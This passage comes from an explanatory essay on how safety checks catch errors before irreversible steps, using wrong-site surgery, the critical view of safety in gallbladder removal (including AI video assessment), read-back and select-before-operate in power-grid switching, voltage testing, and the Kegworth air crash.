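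Whether step 2 catches an error depends on what the team compares. For example, a clerk might type "left knee" on the operating list for a woman whose right knee is damaged. If the surgeon reads "left knee" from the list and the nurse checks it against the same list, they will agree and miss the error. The consent form, the ink mark on the skin and the scan could each reveal the mistake, unless someone copied them from the list too. The patient knows which knee hurts, but she will be asleep by the time-out, so the team has to ask her before the anaesthetic.

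### Wrong-site surgery still happens

English hospitals report "never events", serious incidents that they should always be able to prevent. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026) gives a provisional count of 403 between April 2025 and March 2026. Wrong-site surgery was the largest group, with 166 cases.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Procedure on the wrong side or site | 40 |
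| Nerve block (local anaesthetic around a nerve) at the wrong site | 38 |
| Injection into the wrong side or site | 30 |
| Wrong skin lesion removed or sampled | 22 |
| Procedure intended for another patient | 17 |
| Other | 19 |

Nerve blocks and injections make up 41% of these cases. An anaesthetist usually gives a nerve block before the surgeon begins, so a time-out just before the incision comes too late to prevent an error in the block. The block's commit point is when the needle goes in, and British anaesthetists have a separate pause just before it, called "Stop Before You Block".

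The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) covers 127 wrong surgeries in American health care. Of these, 86 were at the wrong site, including 48 on the wrong side of the body. None of the patients died, but 36% suffered severe permanent harm. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number is unknown, and the rise from 112 the year before may not reflect a real increase.

Missing or incomplete time-outs accounted for about 150 (10%) of the 1,520 contributing factors in the American cases. That is more than the number of wrong surgeries, so investigators must have counted some time-out failures more than once per case. Such failures were probably involved in far more than 10% of the cases.

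### Fewer deaths in eight cities, no clear change in Ontario

Haynes and colleagues tested the whole WHO checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008, they followed patients before and after each hospital introduced the checklist, and found that deaths and complications fell sharply.

A much larger test took place in Ontario when its health ministry decided to publish how often each hospital used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. Most hospitals used a Canadian version.

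| | Eight cities, before | Eight cities, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not a halving of deaths.

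Ontario's patients had less to gain, since about 61% of them had day surgery and a fifth of the procedures were on the eye. In the eight-city study, only about a tenth were outpatients. Even there, the death rate in the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. But the mix of patients can't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results, because the death rate among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

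Some of the improvement in the eight cities had little to do with preventing misreadings. At one hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That hospital accounted for about a third of the overall fall in complications, although the result held when Haynes and colleagues left out any one hospital.

At another hospital, staff had confirmed every patient's identity and operative site aloud even before the study. For 94% of patients, they carried out all six safety steps that the researchers measured, both before and after the checklist was introduced. Yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings, which nobody measured, may have helped. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues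 found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but staff would have known about the study even without one.

### Ticked but not performed

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from July 2010 onwards. They supplied these figures themselves and had a reason to report high ones, because the ministry published them under each hospital's name. In an editorial on the study, Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, objected that 100% compliance was unlikely (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist, 2014).

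Evidence from other hospitals supports his doubt. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. In Colorado, hospitals said using a checklist was standard practice, but when Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to 854 operations at ten of them, they found that teams often did not fully comply (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015).

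Poor use could explain much of the Ontario result. Suppose a properly performed checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight cities, and Ontario's teams performed it properly in 39% of operations, as in the Dutch hospital. Deaths would have fallen by 0.39 × 47%, or about 18%, which is just within the range consistent with the Ontario data. But nobody measured how well Ontario's teams used the checklist, and the 47% may be too high.

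After the Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for those whose teams didn't use it at all. Most of that gap probably reflects differences between the patients rather than the effect of completing the checklist. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death is more likely to skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the team uses it.

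A team that holds a time-out may still leave out important information. In *Information transfer in multidisciplinary operating room teams*, Cumin, Skilton and Weller (2017) gave members of 20 surgical teams separate facts about simulated patients. In 89 of 234 cases (38%), nobody mentioned the fact. Teams were five times as likely to recall a fact if someone raised it in a briefing, sign-in or time-out as if it came up only at other moments. The facts people chose to raise may have been more memorable to begin with, as with the anaesthetists' read-backs.

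The studies in Ontario and the eight cities cannot show whether a time-out prevents wrong-site surgery, because neither team counted it as a complication and it is too rare to affect the death rate. If one operation in 50,000 were on the wrong site (an invented rate), Ontario's 109,341 operations before the checklist would have included about two. The main argument for confirming the patient, site and procedure is that the check takes little time and targets a severe error that is easy to recognise once someone looks.

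### One duct mistaken for another

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. Bile flows from the liver to the intestine through the main bile duct, and a short side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to this duct. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon closes the cystic duct and a small artery with clips, cuts both, and peels the gallbladder away from the liver. The surgeon must leave the main bile duct in place so that bile can still reach the intestine.

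Surgeons usually remove the gallbladder through small openings, using a camera and long instruments. The typical serious error is to mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder to expose the area, the two ducts can line up and look like a single tube leading into the gallbladder, especially if fat or scar tissue hides the place where they join. The surgeon then clips and cuts the main duct, believing it is the cystic duct. Some people also have an unusual duct from the right side of the liver, and *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* describes how surgeons mistake it for the cystic duct.

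Such an injury can cause infection in the abdomen, scarring that blocks the ducts, and years of further treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) puts the rate of major injuries at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, and the rate including milder injuries and bile leaks at 0.4–1.5%.

*Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 injuries using research on human perception and error. They concluded that a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97% of cases, and that poor hand skill accounted for very few. Even when surgeons noticed something irregular, they did not correct the mistake. A surgeon who is sure she has found the cystic duct can explain an extra tube as an odd blood vessel, and a duct that looks too wide as the effect of inflammation.

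The 97% figure is a judgement, since the reviewers knew that each operation had ended in an injury and had to infer what the surgeon had seen. The sample also excludes surgeons who had the same illusion but noticed it in time. Still, Dekker and Hugh (2008), in *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, observe that even experienced surgeons cause these injuries too often, as one would expect if the problem lay in perception.

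Surgeons therefore need a test that would give a different result if they had the wrong duct. More practice with the instruments would not be enough, and neither would telling surgeons to cut only when they feel certain. A surgeon looking at the wrong duct can feel as certain as one looking at the right duct, just as Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

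### The critical view of safety

Steven Strasberg, an American surgeon, and his colleagues described such a test in 1995. The surgeon may clip or cut a duct only after meeting three conditions:

1. She has cleared the fat and scar tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the main bile duct and the liver.
2. She has separated the lowest third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the surface it was attached to is visible.
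3. She can see two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder. These should be the cystic duct and the artery.

If she has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, checking these conditions should reveal the error. The main duct runs past the gallbladder to the liver, so once she has cleared the tissue, she should see it continuing upward or see an extra tube. The third condition means little without the other two, because uncleared fat can easily hide a third tube.

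In a badly inflamed gallbladder, the tissues may stick together so firmly that the surgeon can't meet the conditions safely. She can ask a colleague to look, or inject dye into the ducts and take an X-ray to see where they lead. If the anatomy is still unclear, she can remove only part of the gallbladder and leave the part nearest the ducts. She can also drain the gallbladder and stop, or switch to open surgery through a larger cut, though the scar tissue will still be there and she will still have to identify the duct.

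Surgeons call these alternatives "bail-outs", and each has a drawback. The part of the gallbladder left behind can leak bile or form new stones, an open operation takes longer to recover from, and a patient with a drain may need a second operation. Doctors can usually treat these problems more easily than a severed main bile duct.

### How often surgeons achieve the view

Video reviews show that surgeons achieve the view much less often than one would hope. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports on 169 operations by 124 surgeons in China's Sichuan province in September 2021. An AI system analysed the videos, and expert surgeons corrected its results. Excluding cases where the surgeon went straight to a bail-out, surgeons achieved the view in 18 of 99 operations without inflammation and 6 of 61 with it, or 15% overall.

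Of the 105 surgeons who completed a questionnaire, 81% understood the basic idea of the view, but only five could state all three conditions correctly. Those who misunderstood the second or third condition were much more likely to fail to achieve the view. A surgeon who thinks it just means seeing two tubes may sincerely but mistakenly report having achieved it.

Video rates vary a good deal between places. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (2026) cites published rates as low as 10.8% and describes a programme using AI video analysis in which the rate rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months. The Hawthorne effect may explain part of that rise.

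Operation notes are a poor substitute for video. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* relied on notes and found higher rates of achieving the view in emergencies and among surgeons who did not specialise in the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers suggest that these surgeons may have written their notes differently rather than operated better.

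Surgeons learn little from experience about the danger of cutting without the full view, because they have almost always identified the duct correctly anyway. If major injuries occur in 0.3% of operations, a surgeon who does 100 a year will cause one about every three years.

### Does the view prevent injuries?

Because injuries are so rare, a study would have to be very large to show that the view prevents them. If p₁ is the injury rate without the view and p₂ the rate with it, the number of operations needed in each group is roughly

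n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Researchers would need about 9,400 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of bile duct injury from 0.5% to 0.25% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study based on operation notes recorded no bile duct injuries, so it could not test whether the critical view of safety had any effect on them.

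Comparing operations in which surgeons did and didn't achieve the view would be easier but misleading, because inflammation makes the view harder to achieve and injury more likely. Operations without the view would therefore have more injuries even if achieving it prevented none.

*Assessment of Structured Education on Young Surgeons' Ability* (El Sayed, Abd El Naser and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "CVS Paradox", in which injury rates have stayed stable in some centres even though surgeons report using the critical view of safety (CVS). *When Critical View of Safety Fails* reports that injuries to the main duct continue at 0.3–0.7%, three times the rate in open surgery, despite the view and other safety measures.

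The video evidence could explain why injury rates have stayed stable. Suppose the view prevents two-thirds of injuries, but surgeons achieve it in only 15% of operations, whatever they report. If the injury rate would otherwise be 0.5%, it would fall by a tenth, to 0.45%. Researchers would need almost 300,000 operations in each group to detect that. Stable injury rates are therefore only weak evidence against the view, though they don't support it either. The best reason to use it is still anatomical, because a surgeon who has really met all three conditions is unlikely to be holding the main duct by mistake.

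### Software that judges the view

The surgeon who may be misreading the anatomy also decides whether the conditions for the critical view are met. Even if she knows the conditions well, she may see two tubes because she expects two. A second surgeon could judge the view independently, but hospitals seldom have one to spare for every gallbladder removal, so researchers have trained AI systems to judge it from the camera's video.

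*The digital scalpel* (2026) describes two clinical studies. In one, an AI system assessed a series of planned operations, and expert reviewers who did not know its verdicts agreed with them in every case. In the other, a system analysed live video during surgery. It confirmed the view whenever the operating surgeons achieved it, and withheld confirmation in every case where inflammation or distorted anatomy prevented them from doing so.

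A perfect score in a small study can still be consistent with a meaningful error rate, as with the 75 faultless orders in Cincinnati. Almost all the evidence also comes from planned operations at single hospitals, mostly on gallbladders with little inflammation. *The digital scalpel* points out that a good surgeon needs the least help with these cases, and that AI systems are most likely to fail on the inflamed gallbladders that lead to most injuries.

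Agreement with the operating surgeon is also a weaker test than agreement with independent experts, because the system needs to disagree when the surgeon is confident but wrong. Such cases are so rare that a small live study may not include any. Researchers could test for this more directly by running the software on recordings of operations that ended in an injury and checking whether it would have withheld confirmation before the surgeon applied the first clip.

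Other systems guide the surgeon earlier in the operation. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained at Keio University in Tokyo on 73 videos. On the screen, it highlights the surface of the gallbladder, where the surgeon should be working, and marks an area around the main bile duct as a warning. This may keep her away from the main duct, but it does not tell her whether she has met the three conditions.

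All of these systems only give advice, so a surgeon who disagrees can still close the clip, whereas software can refuse to run an AI agent's command. A hospital could make the check mandatory by having the nurse hand over the clips only after the software or a second surgeon has confirmed the view.

At the rate in the Sichuan videos, such a gate would stop 85 of every 100 operations at the first attempt to clip. If 0.5% of those would have ended in an injury, the gate would stop about 200 operations for each injury it might prevent. Many of the other 199 might need only a little more dissection before the surgeon met the conditions. But in a badly inflamed gallbladder, further dissection can itself injure the main duct, so the hospital's rule would have to let the surgeon choose a bail-out procedure instead of dissecting further to meet the conditions.

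## Switching high-voltage equipment on a power grid

American rules require line workers to test a high-voltage conductor for voltage before they treat it as dead. A hospital could impose a similar requirement before a surgeon clips a duct, but the voltage test protects the people doing the work. The earlier steps, in which people pass on spoken instructions and computers send commands to switches, have their own checks.

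### Taking a line out of service

Suppose a crew has to replace a cracked insulator on a line between two substations, Alder and Birch (an invented case). At each end the line has a circuit breaker, which can interrupt a heavy current, and a disconnect switch, which cannot do so safely but leaves a visible gap. The rule for line work from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sets the order of the steps:

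1. The crew leader asks the system operator, who runs the grid from a control room, to take the line out of service.
2. The operator opens the breakers by remote control, and technicians open the disconnect switches. They disable the switches and tag them to show that people are at work.
3. The operator gives the crew leader a clearance to begin.
4. The crew tests the line for voltage.
5. The crew connects the line to the earth with cables called grounds. If someone switches the line on by mistake, the current flows into the earth and protective equipment cuts it off.

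The job has at least five commit points, including one when the operator restores power at the end.

| Last moment before | Dangerous mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the breakers | This is the wrong line | Customers lose power or other lines overload |
| Opening a disconnect switch | A breaker is still closed | An electric arc causes a fault |
| Attaching the grounds | The line is still live | A short circuit close to the crew |
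| Touching the conductor | The line is still live | Electrocution |
| Closing the breakers again | Someone is still on the line | Electrocution |

OSHA waives the request to the operator and the tags when a single crew can see the switch and has sole control of it. This removes the risk of a misunderstanding between the crew and an operator, but the crew must still test and ground the line.

### Who repeats what

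The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the continent's large power grids. Its *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) covers the instructions grid operators give to each other, to power plants and to local distributors. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved it in 2015.

Someone who receives a spoken instruction must either repeat it and wait for confirmation, or ask to hear it again. The person who gave it has three duties:

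- confirm the repetition if it is correct
- give the instruction again if the repetition is wrong or the receiver asks
- take some other action if no answer comes or the receiver has not understood

For example, the operator might say, "Open disconnect 412 at Alder." The technician answers, "I'm opening disconnect 412 at Alder," and the operator says, "That's correct." The technician doesn't touch the switch until he hears that confirmation.

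The repetition is "not necessarily verbatim", so the receiver may restate the instruction in different words. A restatement can reveal more than an exact repetition, as it did with Ben's night doctor, but the sender then has to judge whether the different words mean the same thing. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, a law firm's digest of penalties under an earlier version of the standard, includes a case from 2014. Peak Reliability, which oversaw much of the western grid, told a transmission operator to keep the flow on one path under 1,300 MW. The transmission operator repeated the limit as 1,332 MW because it was measuring at a different place. Both figures led to the same action, but Peak's operator did not ask about the difference.

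During an emergency, every failure to complete the exchange violates COM-002-4. At other times, a single lapse does not, but companies must have a written procedure that requires the exchange, train their staff, and review staff performance at least once a year. When an operator sends one instruction to many people, only one of them has to confirm receiving it, so the others could misunderstand it without anyone noticing.

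Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington State, uses three-part communication for switching too. *Communications*, part of its switching manual, also requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee who will operate the switch or receive the clearance. The two must first confirm each other's identity.

### When the exchange fails

A direct call might have prevented two mistakes involving the same manager on 16 September 2021. The manager relayed instructions from PJM, the regional grid operator, to power plants, according to NERC's *Full Notice of Penalty regarding Hamilton Liberty, LLC* (2025). The manager's office had lost internet phone service, so staff were using mobile phones.

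PJM wanted Units 3 and 4 at the Rock Springs plant in Maryland to run. A manager gave the request to the plant's operator, who did not hear it clearly and read it back as "PJM requesting Unit 4 on for economics". The manager made a hear-back error by not noticing that the read-back omitted Unit 3. A colleague of the manager later called to ask why Unit 3 had not started, and the plant's operator found the mistake by listening to the recordings. PJM cancelled its request for Unit 3 after 72 minutes.

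At the Liberty plant in Pennsylvania, PJM had approved a test of a 453.5 MW generator except for one part, which might have made the generator unstable. The manager told the plant to start the test but didn't mention the exception, and the plant carried out the forbidden part too. Repeating the manager's words exactly would not have revealed the omission. If the plant's operator had instead listed each part of the test, the manager might have remembered the exception.

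The two plants paid penalties of $25,000 and $85,000 for not following PJM's instructions. No harm is known to have resulted. NERC found no breach of COM-002-4 in either case, because nobody had declared an emergency.

Peak Reliability broke the standard in an emergency in October 2017, after a fault disconnected the grids of British Columbia and Alberta from the western United States. NERC's *Full Notice of Penalty regarding Peak Reliability* (2019) reports that transmission operators accurately repeated the instructions for reconnecting the grids, but Peak's operator did not confirm any of the repetitions. The transmission operators had to guess whether he agreed or had stopped listening, though the missing confirmations did not directly cause confusion.

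His more serious mistake was to allow the reconnection without making sure that the frequency was stable on both sides. The frequency stayed below the normal 60 Hz for another 11 minutes. Peak had a checklist for this, a precondition gate, but he did not follow it. Confirming every repetition would not have made up for that. Peak paid $2.3 million for five violations combined, so the amount does not show how seriously regulators took the missing confirmations.

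Skipping read-back often does no harm. White & Case reports that recipients failed to repeat 56 instructions from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, between August 2007 and September 2008, but eventually carried out all of them. This is weak evidence against read-back, because even if people misunderstood 1% of instructions, they would still get all 56 right more than half the time.

In a 2013 case from the same digest, the utility PacifiCorp told two distributors to cut demand by 20 MW and 10 MW. Its operator answered someone else's question before the distributors could repeat the instruction, and they cut 38 MW and 21.85 MW. They may have had a practical reason, such as the size of the blocks they could switch off, but PacifiCorp would have learned what they planned to do if they had restated the instruction.

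A worker can also understand an instruction but not follow it. At Lincoln Electric System in Nebraska, a switchman found he could not complete a switching sequence as ordered and used a different one without calling the control room. Switching in the wrong order can cause an arc, so the new sequence needed its own read-back, just as a corrected air traffic clearance does.

These files record only broken rules, so they can't be used to calculate error rates, but they can be used to estimate how much time read-back takes. The 56 unrepeated instructions were 2.1% of ERCOT's total, so the total was about 2,670, or six or seven a day. At ten seconds each, repeating them all would take about a minute a day.

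The average does not show what happens in an emergency, when instructions come close together. In comments that NERC (2013) collected on the draft standard, one respondent warned that having to repeat an instruction could make a precarious situation worse. The objection is plausible, but acting on a misheard instruction can also do the most damage in an emergency.

### Select before operate

When the operator opens the Alder breaker, she uses a computer, which sends the command to a remote unit in the substation. Many grids use a protocol called DNP3 for such messages. It offers a procedure called select before operate, which splits a command into two steps. Suppose the breaker is output 7 on the remote unit, and the engineers have set a limit of ten seconds between the steps:

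1. The control centre sends SELECT, output 7, open.
2. The remote unit prepares output 7 without activating it, starts a timer and replies with output 7, open, SUCCESS.
3. The control centre's computer compares the reply with its request. They match, so it sends OPERATE, output 7, open.
4. The remote unit compares this message with the selection. They match and only two seconds have passed, so it opens the breaker and replies SUCCESS.

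Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* describes the first message, SELECT, as arming the output. The remote unit rejects the second message, OPERATE, with the code TIMEOUT if it arrives too late, or NO_SELECT if no matching SELECT came before it. A Siemens manual lists both DNP3 response codes.

This is a read-back and hear-back between machines. If a fault changed 7 to 9 in the first message, the reply would contain 9, and the control centre would not send OPERATE. If the fault changed the second message, the remote unit would reject it. The computers make these comparisons every time, whereas air traffic controllers miss many wrong read-backs.

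The timer guards against acting on an outdated selection, for example if another line failed while the operator was on the phone. AVEVA's control software guide, *SELECT and OPERATE*, adds that the next request after a selection must be OPERATE, and that a remote unit can handle only one such sequence at a time.

However, the computer compares the reply with the message it sent, not with what the operator meant. If she selects breaker 9 by mistake, both messages and both replies will contain 9, and the wrong breaker will open. The procedure also fails if an engineer has connected output 7 to the wrong breaker, since all the messages will still contain 7.

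The two steps could help the operator choose the right breaker if the screen paused after the selection, showed the breaker's name and made her compare it with the written switching order. If the software sends both messages after a single click, she has no chance to make that comparison.

DNP3 also allows operators to skip the selection. Elipse's *DNP 3.0 Master Driver* lists a "direct operate" command that selects and operates in one message, and a faster version that gets no reply. Select before operate is therefore a reliable safeguard only if the equipment rejects direct commands. On one ABB relay, engineers can set the breaker to accept either direct or two-step control, and the relay rejects commands of the other kind.

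IEC 61850, a newer family of standards for substations, has its own version of this sequence. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes a variant in which only the computer that selected a device can continue the sequence. The device also monitors the equipment's reported position, and a final message ends the sequence. This adds a check of the predicted position against the observed one. If a breaker still reports "closed" after an "open" command, the operator knows that something has gone wrong before she sends a technician to the disconnect switch.

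### The breaker that looked open

A breaker can show the wrong position. High-voltage power travels along three conductors, called phases, and a breaker has to interrupt all three. NERC's *Verification of Apparatus State within Switching Procedures* (2010) describes a breaker at a power station that opened on only two of them. The mechanism for the third had failed, but the breaker still showed "open".

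The staff went on to the next step and opened a disconnect switch that was still live. This caused a fault that cut off all six 230,000-volt lines feeding the station's switchyard, and then cut off three generators. Neither a read-back nor select before operate would have caught the failure, because the staff had opened the right breaker.

The company changed its procedures so that staff verify all three phases before they operate a disconnect switch. NERC recommends looking at the breaker itself or using equipment that senses voltage.

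### Testing the tester

The crew on the line cannot rely on an indicator in a substation either, so they test the conductor. They use the tester three times:

1. On a source they know is live, where it should show voltage.
2. On the line, where it should show none.
3. On the live source again, where it should show voltage.

In step 2, a broken tester gives the same reading as a dead line. Step 1 shows that the tester worked a moment ago, but it may have failed since then because the battery ran out or someone dropped it on the way up the tower. Only step 3 can reveal such a failure. If the tester now shows nothing on the live source, the crew must disregard the reading from the line and start again with another tester.

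Suppose one in 1,000 lines that crews believe to be dead is still live, and the tester fails between steps 1 and 2 in one job in 1,000 (invented figures). If the two are unrelated, then without the third step a crew will wrongly conclude that a live line is dead once in a million jobs. If the third step takes ten seconds, catching each such error takes about 2,800 hours of extra testing, which is a modest amount of time when the error could kill someone.

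OSHA's rule for line work requires crews to test for voltage before attaching grounds, but its steps for taking a line out of service do not include checking the tester. *Selection and use of work practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), which covers electrical work more generally, requires workers to check the tester immediately before and immediately after the test when the voltage is above 600 volts.

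The same rule requires the test to cover voltage from unexpected sources. A disconnected line can pick up voltage from a live line beside it, or a customer's generator can feed power back into it. The line can therefore be dangerous even when the right switches are open.

The three steps do not show that the tester is suitable for the job. Some testers cannot detect direct current, or alternating current inside a shielded cable, so they could respond correctly to an ordinary live source both times and still miss the voltage on the equipment. A worker can also test one conductor and then touch another, or test only two of the three phases.

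### Message, target and state

The three checks cover different mistakes.

| Check | Tests the message? | Tests the choice of target? | Tests the state of the equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part communication | Yes | Only if someone compares it with the plan | No |
| Select before operate | Yes | Only if the operator reviews the selection | Only the reported position, in some versions |
| Voltage test | No | Yes, for the conductor the crew tests | Yes, at the time of the test |

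Suppose the operator confuses two lines and opens the breakers on the wrong one. Her computer and the remote unit agree on every message, and the crew leader correctly reads back a clearance for the line he asked for. The crew then tests that line for voltage and finds it live. The test catches the error no matter who made it, because it does not depend on what people said or typed.

But the customers on the other line have already lost power by the time of the voltage test. The test comes after the first commit point, so it can protect only the later commit points. To prevent the blackout, the operator would have had to compare her selection with the switching order before she opened the breakers.

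The last commit point comes when the operator switches the line back on. Before then, OSHA makes the crew leader responsible for warning everyone, making sure that they are clear of the line and that the grounds are off, and reporting this to the operator. A voltage test cannot replace these checks because it does not show whether anyone is still up a tower. Normally, only the crew leader who requested the clearance may release it. If several crews are working on the line, nobody may start to restore power until every crew has released its clearance.

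## The Kegworth crash: a result that seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in one engine of a Boeing 737-400. The pilots throttled back the other engine, and the aircraft stopped shaking. They took this as a sign that they had chosen the right engine, but, like a reading from an unchecked voltage tester, it could look the same whether they were right or wrong. Eighteen minutes later the damaged engine lost power, and the aircraft crashed on the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth in Leicestershire. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

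### From a broken blade to the wrong engine

Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's two recorders for the British government. The British Midland crew were climbing through 28,300 feet from Heathrow to Belfast when the outer part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning, but no fire warning sounded. The commander took control and asked which engine was failing. The first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one."

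| Time after the blade broke | What the crew did | What the left engine was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds | The commander said "Okay, throttle it back", and the first officer closed the right throttle | Surging until then, then running steadily, with its vibration gauge at maximum |
| 43 seconds | The commander ordered a shutdown, then decided to wait | Running steadily, gauge at maximum |
| 2 min 7 s | The first officer cut the fuel to the right engine | Running steadily, gauge at maximum |
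| 7 min 23 s | The commander began to review what had happened | Idling in the descent, gauge only a little above normal |
| 15 min | The commander added power | Responding, with vibration back at maximum |
| 18 min 44 s | The pilots tried to restart the right engine, 900 feet above the ground | Losing power |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hit the ground | |

The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. The right engine's readings stayed normal throughout, while the left engine's fan speed swung between 99% and 74%. The left engine was fairly stable for six seconds in the middle, and Trimble suggests the first officer may have looked only then.

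The commander said he had suspected the right engine because the smoke seemed to come from the passenger cabin, which he thought got most of its air from that engine. But the left engine supplies the cabin too, and he had smelled the fumes in the cockpit. Trimble doubts this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds available, and thinks the commander probably just trusted the first officer. The aircraft also rolled 16 degrees to the left before the first officer closed the throttle, a hint that the left engine was losing thrust.

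### Why the left engine settled down

A jet engine can surge when the smooth flow of air through its compressor breaks down. The engine bangs, shakes and loses thrust until the flow recovers. The missing piece of blade disturbed the air entering the left engine, so the engine could no longer sustain full climb power. The autothrottle, which moves the throttles to hold a chosen fan speed, kept adjusting the power as the fan speed rose and fell. The engine surged four times in about 20 seconds.

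Before closing the right throttle, the crew disconnected the autothrottle, which had just set the left throttle slightly below climb power. The left throttle was not moved up again, and the left engine recovered and settled at 96% fan speed. Trimble considers the disconnection the most probable reason for the recovery, which by chance began almost exactly as the right throttle closed.

So the crew probably stopped the shaking by disconnecting the autothrottle, which they did to prepare for throttling back the right engine. If they had waited a few seconds before moving the right throttle, the shaking would probably have stopped while the right engine was still at full power, and they would have had no reason to attribute the change to that throttle.

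The burning smell came from blade tips scraping the lining of the left engine, and the air conditioning, which draws its air from the engines, carried the fumes inside. The scraping probably almost stopped once the engine slowed for the descent. The first officer had said that they still had smoke after he closed the right throttle. The commander remembered the smoke clearing as soon as they shut down the right engine, which finally convinced him that they had shut down the correct one.

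The vibration had not stopped, however. The left engine's gauge stayed at maximum for about three minutes, and many passengers still felt the shaking.

### How much the end of the shaking proved

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a diagnosis:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the diagnosis is right ÷ probability of the observation if it is wrong

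Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose the pilots think each engine is equally likely to be faulty, so the odds are 1 to 1. The table uses invented percentages to compare two observations they might make after throttling back the right engine.

| Observation | Probability if the right engine is faulty | Probability if the left engine is faulty | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards that the right engine is faulty |
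|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shaking stops | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| The left engine's vibration gauge reads normal | 90% | 4.5% | 20 | 95% |

A ratio of 1.2 raises the chance that the right engine is faulty from 50% to 55%, so the pilots have learned almost nothing, although the end of violent shaking must feel like strong proof. A ratio of 20 gives them good reason to act. An abnormal gauge reading, like the one at Kegworth, is also informative. The ratio is then 10% ÷ 95.5%, or about 0.1, and the chance that the right engine is faulty falls below 10%.

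The Kegworth pilots would surely have put the first ratio much higher than 1.2. As far as they knew, closing the throttle of a healthy engine could not stop a damaged one from shaking. If they had given the shaking a 5% chance of stopping that way, the ratio would have been 18, and they would have been about 95% sure that they had throttled back the damaged engine. Trimble writes that only an exceptional crew would have doubted the connection between their action and such a welcome result. Calculating a likelihood ratio doesn't protect someone who doesn't know what else could produce the same observation.

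Later signs also seemed to support the diagnosis. The smoke cleared, the left engine ran quietly in the descent, and it responded when the commander needed more power. But all three happened because a damaged engine could still run for a while. Counting them as separate pieces of evidence would have made the pilots more confident without making their diagnosis more likely to be right.

### Evidence that reached the wrong people

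Three cabin attendants and many passengers saw flames or sparks from the left engine. When the commander announced that he had shut down the right engine, some of these passengers were puzzled, but none of them told the crew. They may have thought he had misspoken, or that he knew more than they did. The attendants who had seen the flames did not take in the word "right".

The commander asked the senior attendant, "Did you get smoke in the cabin back there?" and was told that they had. Damage to either engine could have put smoke in the cabin, so the answer was little help in telling which one was damaged (its likelihood ratio was near 1). If he had asked which side the trouble was on, the reply could have changed his mind.

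The commander began his review by asking what indications they had seen, and he recalled rapid vibration and smoke. Neither showed which engine was at fault. Air traffic control then gave him a new heading, a lower altitude and a different radio frequency. The first officer started a checklist, a controller asked for a test call to the fire service, and the commander never returned to his question. By then the reading on the left engine's gauge had fallen to near normal, so checking the instruments again might not have revealed the mistake.

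Trimble also examined why neither pilot had noticed the vibration gauge earlier. Its pointer was a small light beside a brighter-looking display of the same colour, and those on older aircraft had been so unreliable that many pilots ignored them. Neither pilot had practised using a vibration gauge to diagnose a fault. The 31 safety recommendations included a warning to alert pilots when a gauge reached its maximum, joint emergency training for pilots and cabin crew, and more simulator practice in making decisions.

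### Checks designed to tell right from wrong

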